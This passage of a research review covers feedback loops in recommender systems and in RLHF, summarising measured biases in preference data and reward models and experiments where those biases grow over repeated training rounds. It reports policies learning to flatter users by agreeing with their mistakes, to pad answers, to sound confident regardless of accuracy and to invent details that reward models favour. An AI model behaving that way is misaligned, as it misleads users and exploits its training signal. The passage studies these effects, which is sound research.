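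The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because its users accept films according to their position in the list. They never reject a highly ranked film because they dislike it, so their real tastes cannot correct the recommender.

### Individual and collective diversity

Recommendations can increase the variety of items each person consumes while reducing the variety consumed across the group. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues illustrate this in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B, each person consumes two items instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes only two different items instead of four.

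In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 customers. They ran seven recommenders for 24 simulated months, retraining them as purchases accumulated, and varied the share of purchases that customers chose from the recommendations (the adoption rate). They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them.

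Going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average customer's Gini coefficient by between 11% and 35%, which means each customer's purchases were spread more evenly. Purchases across all customers became more concentrated with most recommenders, but the effect depended heavily on the algorithm. LightGCN more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases, while NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven, reduced it by up to a third and left collective diversity almost unchanged.

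The same group's *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026) adds listening records from the music service Last.fm and changes the interpretation. At the end of the simulation, individual diversity was again generally higher in runs with higher adoption rates. But within each run, where the adoption rate was fixed, it fell from month to month on both platforms. The apparent gain comes from comparing different runs at one moment, not from following the same users over time.

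Not all of this decline comes from recommendations, because the tested adoption rates include zero. Even when simulated users choose for themselves, 80% of their options are bestsellers or things they have bought before. The individual Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of variety because it counts only the items a person has consumed, so someone who buys just two products, each equally often, appears perfectly diverse. According to the paper, one algorithm's apparent gain on Last.fm came from listeners dividing their time differently among familiar music.

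On Amazon, with the most concentrating algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, but on Last.fm it changed little. On both platforms, the rise in concentration slowed over the months, which suggests that it levels off before a few items account for everything users choose.

### Tests on real users

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a 2009 paper by Fleder and Hosanagar, used a model and simulations to argue that some common recommenders reduce the diversity of sales. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this with 1.1 million users of a large retailer's Canadian website over two weeks in 2013. One group saw products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item, a second saw products also bought by people who had bought the item, and a control group saw no recommendations.

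Both recommenders made total sales more concentrated, as most of the simulations would predict. Niche products sold more than they did without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share. The results did not clearly show individuals buying a narrower range of products, but most buyers bought only one item, so the experiment could reveal little about individual diversity.

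An experiment on Spotify had the opposite result. Holtz and colleagues analysed 852,937 users who had never listened to a podcast on the service. Some received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and others received the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personal recommendations increased podcast listening by 29%. Among people who listened to any podcasts, those who received personal recommendations had 11.5% lower diversity in their individual listening, but 6% higher diversity across the group as a whole.

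The two experiments are less contradictory than they look, because the retailer's control group had no recommendations, whereas Spotify's had a list of hits. Replacing a list of hits with personal suggestions will naturally spread people across more podcasts. The researchers also measured diversity differently, and the Spotify figure for individuals may partly reflect which people started listening because of the recommendations.

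Neither experiment tests compounding well. Spotify did not update its recommendations during the two weeks, so the experiment covers only one pass through the loop. The retailer recomputed its recommendations every three days, but 77% of the users whose behaviour it recorded saw none of them. Therefore $\eta$, in the notation for generated data, was low, so theory would predict little growth from round to round.

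Studies of user records cover longer periods but cannot separate cause from effect as cleanly. Holtz and colleagues describe an analysis of Spotify logs by Anderson and co-authors, in which people listened more narrowly when following algorithmic recommendations than when choosing for themselves. Those who broadened their listening did so by moving away from the recommendations. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of MovieLens in which both the recommended films and the films users engaged with became less diverse over time. People's tastes might have narrowed even without a recommender, as they did in the simulation with no adoption.

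Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues found in *Will the Global Village Fracture into Tribes?* that after consumers received recommendations, those who bought the same amount as before bought a mix of products more like one another's. This fits Chaney and colleagues' finding that recommendations make users more alike, but it doesn't show that the effect grows with retraining.

### Do the simulations depend on their assumptions?

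Winecoff, Sun and colleagues argue in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) that small choices by researchers can decide the result of a simulation. When they rebuilt the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, they paired users by their true tastes instead of the recommender's estimate of those tastes. This changed only one line of code out of hundreds, but it reversed the result for two algorithms, which now made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

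The original pairing may exaggerate the effect because it selects users whom the algorithm already treats alike. Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, which avoids this problem. Every recommender except the random one still made users more alike than the ideal list did.

Winecoff and colleagues also point out that simulations with different results often measure different things. In a simulation by Aridor and co-authors, recommendations kept each user's interests from narrowing but made users more similar to one another. Simulations also model user behaviour differently. Jiang and colleagues assume that users' tastes reinforce themselves, while Chaney and colleagues hold tastes fixed. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes software for such simulations, warns that they can also go wrong without any visible sign.

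Defenders of simulation reply that it can answer questions no other method can. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues that real platforms differ in too many ways at once, whereas researchers can change one feature of a simulation and hold the rest constant. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) accepts that success in a simulation does not guarantee success in practice, but says that simulations can reveal problems before a system reaches users.

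Winecoff and colleagues themselves defend unrealistic models that isolate a single cause, such as Thomas Schelling's model of how mild preferences about neighbours can produce segregated neighbourhoods. On this view, the recommender simulations show that a feedback loop can narrow what people consume, but give little indication of how much this happens on a real platform. The concentration of total sales is the best supported result, because it appears under several models of behaviour and in the retail experiment.

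### How far the comparison with RLHF goes

In RLHF, the policy's answers take the place of the displayed items. Judges compare only answers that the current policy or an earlier one has produced, so rare kinds of answer go unjudged. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is short and plain. With two answers per comparison, 10,000 comparisons will include about 20 such answers. If training makes them fifty times rarer, the next 10,000 comparisons will probably include none. The reward model will still score short, plain answers, but it will have no recent judgements of them to base the scores on.

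As with an item nobody has seen, the lack of approval does not mean that judges dislike these answers. Developers can explore here too by including answers the current policy would rarely give. Bai and colleagues did something similar when they showed judges answers from several versions of their model.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A paid judge sees both answers in a pair instead of a long ranked feed, so the data separate rejected answers from unseen ones. An answer also does not score higher just because it is common, since judges still have to prefer it to the alternative. Thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users, which OpenAI used in its April 2025 update, are closer to clicks because each user normally rates one answer without seeing another.

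Recommenders also have no commonly used equivalent of the KL penalty. The simulated systems can change their rankings completely from one version to the next, so biases may grow faster in them than in RLHF with a strong KL penalty and a fixed reference policy.

The last difference makes language models more vulnerable. A recommender chooses from a catalogue that other people keep adding to, but a policy writes its own answers. If those answers become less varied, nothing restores the variety unless developers add reference data or encourage exploration. Limiting how often each answer appears would not help much, because a policy can repeat the same habit in different answers.

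## How large the biases are in preference data and reward models

Depending on the optimisation pressure, a small reward gap $\Delta$ can be almost harmless or can make the behaviour it favours appear in most answers, so any forecast needs a measured value of $\Delta$. Researchers have looked for these gaps in both human judges' choices and the scores of finished reward models. Most of the judges' preferences are mild, but a few of the reward model gaps are large.

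### Preferences in the judges' choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing preference data. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma's team found that judges were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied answer length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites their work for the finding that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful.

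Both papers examined traits that researchers already suspected. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find the traits instead. For each of seven preference datasets, they reduced the differences between paired answers to 32 numerical features and used a language model to describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out questions that have a correct answer, such as mathematics and code.

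The table shows some of the results. The change in win rate is the win rate of answers with more of the trait than their rival, minus the win rate of answers with less. A change of 19 points therefore means that the answer with more of the trait wins about 59.5% of the time. The last column converts this win rate into a reward gap with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Source of judgements | Trait | Change in win rate (points) | Implied reward gap |
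|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | +0.38 |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 | −0.64 |
| Community Alignment, a dataset about values | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | −0.71 |
| HH-RLHF, paid annotators | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 | +0.14 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection | −14 | −0.28 |
| Reddit users | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | +0.16 |

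These gaps are of the same order as the 0.2 gap in the earlier example, where judges pick the longer answer 55 times in 100. If a reward model reproduced the 0.38 gap for formatting, ideal training would raise the share of formatted answers from 10% to 14% at $\tau = 1$, to 43% at $\tau = 5$, and to more than 99% at $\tau = 20$.

Some of the 0.38 may not be spurious, because answers with headings may also be better organised. Movva and colleagues measured correlations, so they cannot tell whether people voted for these answers because of the formatting itself. But they point out that a reward model can learn a trait from the correlation either way.

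Preferences also conflict between datasets. HH-RLHF annotators favoured answers that deflected unethical requests, while LMArena users disliked refusals more than anything else. Developers often mix such datasets, so the size and even the sign of a reward gap can depend on how much of each they use.

A judge's preferences might also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. The paper proposes a method for auditing this bias but contains no data, and most of the evidence it cites for strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers.

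Their invented figures show why such a bias could matter. If raters make a fifth of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, the average chance of choosing it rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward difference. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not change this shift. The shift would also be hard to measure, because raters who share conditions provide less independent information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

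Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study with 200 prompts and three public checkpoints of Tülu 3 to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. They acknowledge that the pilot could not show whether raters' strain caused any differences they find.

### Agreement with users' mistakes

In the best-of-N experiment described earlier, Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, half agreeing with the user and half correcting mistakes. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored every answer.

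On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged a reply with "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were not clearly less biased.

This figure is the share of prompts on which agreement scored higher, not the size of $\Delta$, so a lead of a hundredth of a point counts the same as a lead of three points. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the average gap over the whole set may well be negative. Some prompts contain no mistake to correct. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

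The direction of the gap, measured on one model's artificial answers, still correctly predicted whether best-of-N selection would make a different model's ordinary answers more or less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of this second model that had further reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence, because the two versions may differ for reasons other than the reward's preference for agreement.

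Newer reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user. They then added a suggestion and recorded how often the reward model favoured it.

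| Reward model | Favours a wrong suggestion | Favours a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The DeBERTa model followed the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The three Skywork models share a training process but have different base models, and their rates for wrong suggestions range from 24% to 43%. The reward model could answer all of these questions, so ignorance of the facts does not explain the result.

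### Length, hedging and position

To separate length from correctness, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). They had the same model lengthen the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the longer version.

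The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had ordinary lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues found that such efforts can overcorrect. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that any particular reward model favours length, as was found in 2023.

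Even for one model, the direction of the length bias can depend on the test. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose with length (correlation 0.27). This figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation within prompts, using general requests with 64 candidate answers each, and found an average absolute correlation of only 0.10 across the five models.

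Hedging had a larger effect. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. A policy trained against such a reward could learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are likely to be correct. The order of the options in an answer also mattered, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

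Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, which it converts into a score. They averaged these lists over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. They then subtracted the part of each list that lay along that direction before computing the score. They did the same for hedging and position.

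| Direction removed | Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | |
| Length | 69.3% | Average within-prompt correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 |
| Position | 69.3% | Differences between positions fell in three of five models |
| Uncertainty | 70.1% | Penalty for hedging fell in all five models |
| All three | 69.3% | |

Accuracy falls by at most 0.8 points, which may overstate the harm. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes an automated search for shortcuts in labelled data, reports that length, formatting and refusal phrases help predict which answers RewardBench 2 marks as better. A reward model that stops using length could therefore lose points on such a benchmark without becoming worse at judging answers. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, removing the length direction raised the accuracy of best-of-64 selection from 62.1%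 to 62.8%.

The method failed for sycophancy because the direction for agreement overlaps with useful information. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. They had similar doubts about a bias towards particular models' writing styles. The correlation between reward and how typical an answer was of a given language model averaged only about 0.1, but its magnitude was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some models. They did not train policies against the corrected reward models, so the effect on a policy's behaviour is untested.

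### Biases nobody had listed

Testing a reward model for known biases, such as favouring length or agreement, cannot reveal a preference that nobody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) therefore automates the search. A language model reads a set of answers with their rewards and proposes traits that might raise the reward. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each trait while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps traits that raise the reward but make the answer worse according to a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then tries variations of those traits.

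They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based Skywork model that Fein and colleagues also tested. It led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidate biases, and 10 passed a strict test on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for extra spaces between words. The search began with one answer that contained a typo, then moved to repeated words and then to spacing. In that run, extra spaces raised the reward by 0.91 on average, although Claude preferred the spaced version in only 22% of pairs.

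The reward model had a more worrying preference on questions about plausible-sounding invented events, where adding made-up details to an answer raised the reward by 2.5 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the version with made-up details should then win 93% of comparisons, but Claude preferred it in only 16%. Even at $\tau = 1$, a gap this large would raise a trait from 10% to 58% of answers in ideal training. This preference also fits the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, whose policies learned to invent details when a different reward model favoured them.

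Some of the preferences appeared only on one kind of prompt. On a broad mixture of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only one of seven formatting traits, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a large bias on some of them.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a much smaller search, on 50 pairs of answers scored by a Mistral-based reward model. It produced six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. The last of these does not necessarily conflict with the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found, since a precise figure may look more expert than an admission of doubt.

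Neither search rules out other biases in a reward model. Wang and colleagues found nothing that passed their filters in 13 of the 20 topics, which may reflect the limits of the search. When they planted known biases in a reward model, the search was most likely to detect them if many of the sampled answers had the trait and many did not. It can easily miss a trait that almost every answer shares.

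### Biases inherited from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward model keeps some of the original model's preferences, so not all of its preferences come from the judges or the comparisons. The researchers gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

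Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to "Freedom" and "Love" respectively. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training.

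To test whether more comparisons would remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models on identical data, changing only the base model. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Larger datasets narrowed it further, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together. With Qwen as a third base model, a gap remained even at that size. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

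There is no correct answer to whether love is greater than freedom, so these preferences are not errors in the way that preferring invented facts is. The experiments also rely mainly on one-word answers, so it is less certain how much the same preferences affect a page of advice.

In Hardt's model of retraining, an accidental preference in the first reward model fades because later rounds don't reintroduce it. But if developers build every new reward model from the same base model, they reintroduce the inherited preference each time. It would then behave more like a bias of the judges, which persists through any number of rounds. Neither Hardt nor Christian and colleagues test this, but it gives developers a reason to vary the base model between rounds.

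### From a measured gap to the policy's own answers

Training depends on the reward gap between answers with and without a trait, among those the current policy writes. Most audits use constructed answers instead, because natural samples may contain too few examples of the trait. Constructed answers allow precise measurement, but the results can be a poor guide to what training will do. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may never learn some of the preferences they found, such as one for triple spaces between words, because such answers are extremely unlikely under the reference policy.

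Constructed answers can also differ in traits other than the intended one, such as length and tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for these differences. Careful rewriting reduces this problem, but testing one trait at a time can miss growth in related traits such as length, as happened in the earlier training runs with edited reward models.

A reward gap also does not measure how much of the preference is deserved, which is hardest to judge for length. Fein and colleagues avoid the problem by using mathematics, where a long and a short solution can both be correct, but they note that the trade-off between length and quality is much harder to measure for open-ended requests. Movva and colleagues hold length constant to study other traits, so their results do not show how much of the preference for length reflects quality.

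*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes using human judgements as the standard for measuring bias in a reward model. People and the reward model compare the same pairs of answers, which differ mainly in one trait. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, an ideal reward model should also choose it about 60% of the time, rather than 50%. This comparison can reveal a preference that the reward model has added or exaggerated, but not a bias that the human judges share, such as a liking for agreement, because a reward model that copies their bias perfectly will match the standard.

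## Experiments in which a bias grows or spreads during training

A reward gap becomes a regular behaviour of the model only if training reinforces the trait that earns more reward. Researchers have tracked several traits through training to see whether this happens, and the clearest round-by-round evidence is for answer length.

### Length over three rounds of DPO

In iterative DPO, the policy writes pairs of answers, a reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and DPO trains the policy on these choices. The new policy then writes the next pairs. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, using the same reward model throughout. Each round started from the latest policy and used it as the reference, so the KL penalty did not limit the total change over the three rounds.

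By the third round, the average answer was about 5,600 characters long (roughly 900 words), compared with 1,376 for the starting model and about 2,000 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning in the long answers.

They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's own. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its raw win rate just by writing more. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4's.

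The raw win rate rose over the rounds, but by the third round the length-controlled win rate was 12%, below the starting model's 17.7%. The 12% is less certain than the growth in length, because a table in the same paper lists 45.5% for iterative DPO with no round given.

Liu and colleagues also ran a version with a length penalty from the second round onwards:

| Round | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
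|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| 1 (no penalty yet) | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| 2 | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| 3 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

The starting model wrote shorter answers than GPT-4, so controlling for length raised its win rate. Once its answers were about as long as GPT-4's, the win rates with and without the control nearly agreed. The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on school mathematics problems, from 72.0% to 65.8%.

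Longer answers explain only part of DPO's gains in win rate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared models before and after one round of DPO. The gain shrank by between a sixth and a third when the answers compared were matched in length.

The runs with and without the penalty used the same reward model and the same number of rounds, so repeated training does not have to make answers longer. But the penalty applies to all growth in length, including growth that makes answers more complete. To find out how much of the increase came from a spurious preference, the researchers would have needed a third run with a reward model without that preference.

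### How a length penalty works

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a length bias grew rapidly within a single round of training. In their dialogue data, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. A small model trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and its answers were longer at higher $\tau$.

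Their penalty subtracts $\alpha$ from the reward for every token, so training maximises $r - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. Solving for $r$ as in ordinary DPO and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right] + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

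Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Liu and colleagues used the same penalty with $\alpha = 0.02$. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the last term equals 1, and the formula gives that answer a 73% chance of winning before the policy has changed. The penalty therefore makes the policy learn less from this pair and more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

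A stronger KL penalty also shortens answers, but it limits useful changes too. On the dialogue task, Park and colleagues trained at higher pressure with a length penalty to match the average answer length of a run at $\tau = 2$. The length-penalised runs moved further from the reference policy and had win rates up to nearly 20% higher.

Biased judgements may not be the only cause of verbosity in DPO, so judges with no preference for length might not be enough to prevent it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, point out that the DPO loss adds up a log-probability ratio for every token. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the total rises by 3 for a 300-token answer but only 2 for a 200-token one. They argue that pairs with a longer preferred answer therefore influence training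 too much, and propose comparing equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens from the two answers.

The problem persisted in models after 2024, although Fein and colleagues found the opposite bias in some newer reward models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's own language model whose average answer grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens after DPO. When the developers switched to reinforcement learning with only the reward model's score, the model learned to write extra questions and answer them. They stopped this with a KL penalty and a length penalty. The length penalty scales the reward according to how much longer the answer is than one from a larger model. The scaling must account for the reward's sign, because halving a reward of −4 would raise it to −2 and so favour the overlong answer.

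### When the policy supplies its own reward

A policy trained with DPO also contains a reward model. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $\pi_1$ the policy after it, the implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy further without an outside judge. They scored each answer by how much training had already raised its probability. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the next training pair.

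The exact solution for one round shows why this can preserve a bias. If DPO reaches its ideal policy for some reward $r$, then $\hat r$ equals $r$ apart from a constant for each prompt. Training $\pi_1$ on $\hat r$ therefore applies the original reward a second time:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\tau r(x,y)} \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{2\tau r(x,y)}$$

In Hardt's terms, the feedback strength $\varphi$ is 1 and there is no new signal, so even an accidental preference never fades. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 10$, the first round raises a trait from 10% to 45% of answers, and the second raises it to 86% without any new judgements. Real training may enlarge the gap further, because always labelling the higher-scoring answer as the winner treats a slight lead as a certain win.

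In the first set of pairs that Chen and colleagues built, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. When they subtracted 0.023 from the reward for every character, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter. They found this penalty by searching for the value that made winners and losers closest in length. The table shows the results of one round of training on these pairs, alone or mixed with the original preference data.

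| Training pairs | Length penalty | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| Policy's own | 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Policy's own | 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Half original data | None | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Half original data | 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Half original data | 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

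Without a length penalty, replacing half of the pairs with original data did not shorten the answers. The original pairs had almost no length bias, so they probably did little to offset the strong bias toward long answers in the new pairs. Doubling the penalty made answers too short and lowered both win rates.

In self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and co-authors introduced in 2024, the policy instead reads and grades its own answers. Chen and colleagues warn that this can also make answers longer with each round, because training reinforces the long answers that the model preferred in the previous round. They tested a simple version on two models for two rounds. For one model, the raw win rate stayed at about 18% in the second round while the length-controlled rate fell from 15.4% to 14.1%, which would fit longer answers without better content. For the other, both rates rose slightly.

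Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, compared an outside reward model with the policy's implicit reward over four rounds of training. Both runs started from a model whose answers averaged 1,409 characters. The average rose to 1,709 with the outside reward model and to 2,412 with the implicit reward, even though the implicit-reward run had a tenth of the nominal optimisation pressure ($\tau = 10$ instead of 100). Length-controlled win rates also rose, from 9.9% to 13.1% with the outside reward model and to 14.2% with the implicit reward, so some of the additional text may have been useful.

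Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify the most prominent feature of each answer, such as clarity or vividness. By the end of both runs, the mix of features had moved away from the starting model's. Two length penalties had little effect in the run with the outside reward model, reducing the final average length from 1,709 characters to 1,689 and 1,613. System prompts that kept the mix of features close to the original human preferences worked better. With them, answers averaged 1,187 characters after four rounds, compared with 1,135 for a starting model trained with such prompts.

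### Formatting and other traits over several rounds

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a preference for formatting in reward models and tested whether it carried over to the policy. They started with about 71,600 comparisons and added a few hundred in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer did not. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model preferred the version with a list in 77.5% of test pairs, up from 51%. Adding the same proportion of comparisons that favoured bold text raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88% of test pairs.

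They then used a reward model with both preferences to train one policy on 60,000 prompts at once and another on three successive batches of 20,000, with the second policy writing new answers for each batch. After the first batch, lists and bold text were already about as common as after the whole single run, and they became more common in later rounds. Both runs used the same number of reward model scores, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. However, the three-batch run also reset the reference policy every round, which allowed the policy to change more in total. The one-round formula would predict the extra growth as optimization pressure accumulates across rounds.

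Side effects can also grow without being deliberately introduced. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a model that turns a language model's internal activity back into text. Over up to six rounds of DPO, its accuracy gains shrank while repetition within its outputs kept increasing. Training only on the preferred outputs brought little improvement, so the gains depended on comparing good outputs with bad ones. The developers chose a checkpoint by its performance on validation data instead of automatically using the last one.

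Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone, over many more rounds. ("Idempotent" means repeating a step changes nothing further.) They gave a model a trait by training it on a small set of examples, had it answer requests for advice, and trained the next model on those answers. With supervised fine-tuning, where each new model started from the original, traits usually stayed constant or faded. In runs with enough data, they persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. This agrees with the theory for loops without selection.

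The exceptions did not recur reliably. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth round or later. In one case, sycophancy grew again in five of ten reruns from the same first model, but in none when they also retrained the first model. When the models wrote and learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

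In Roe and colleagues' iterative DPO experiments, by contrast, optimism and the mystical tone grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. They always labelled the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued each round from the previous policy. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. An automated judge still rated the models from long training runs as fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

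This experiment shows that a trait can compound through the policy, but it gives little evidence about slight biases. The labels always favoured the newest model, which is a much stronger preference than picking the longer answer 55 times in 100. The researchers left sycophancy out of the DPO runs, and they scored each trait on only 12 questions.

### When agreement enters the model

Preference training may add less sycophancy than researchers often assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

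One of the largest later increases in OLMo 3's agreement with the user came from a stage that uses automatic checks instead of preferences. On questions of opinion, its rate of agreement rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% by the final model.

These results do not entirely rule out preference training as a cause of the agreement. Fine-tuning data often contain answers from earlier models that have been through preference training, as with Tülu 3, one of the three models tested. Agreement learned from those answers would appear at the fine-tuning stage. Yang and colleagues also followed only one pass through training, so they could not observe compounding over repeated rounds.

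### Spread from one trait to another

Suppressing one trait can increase another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

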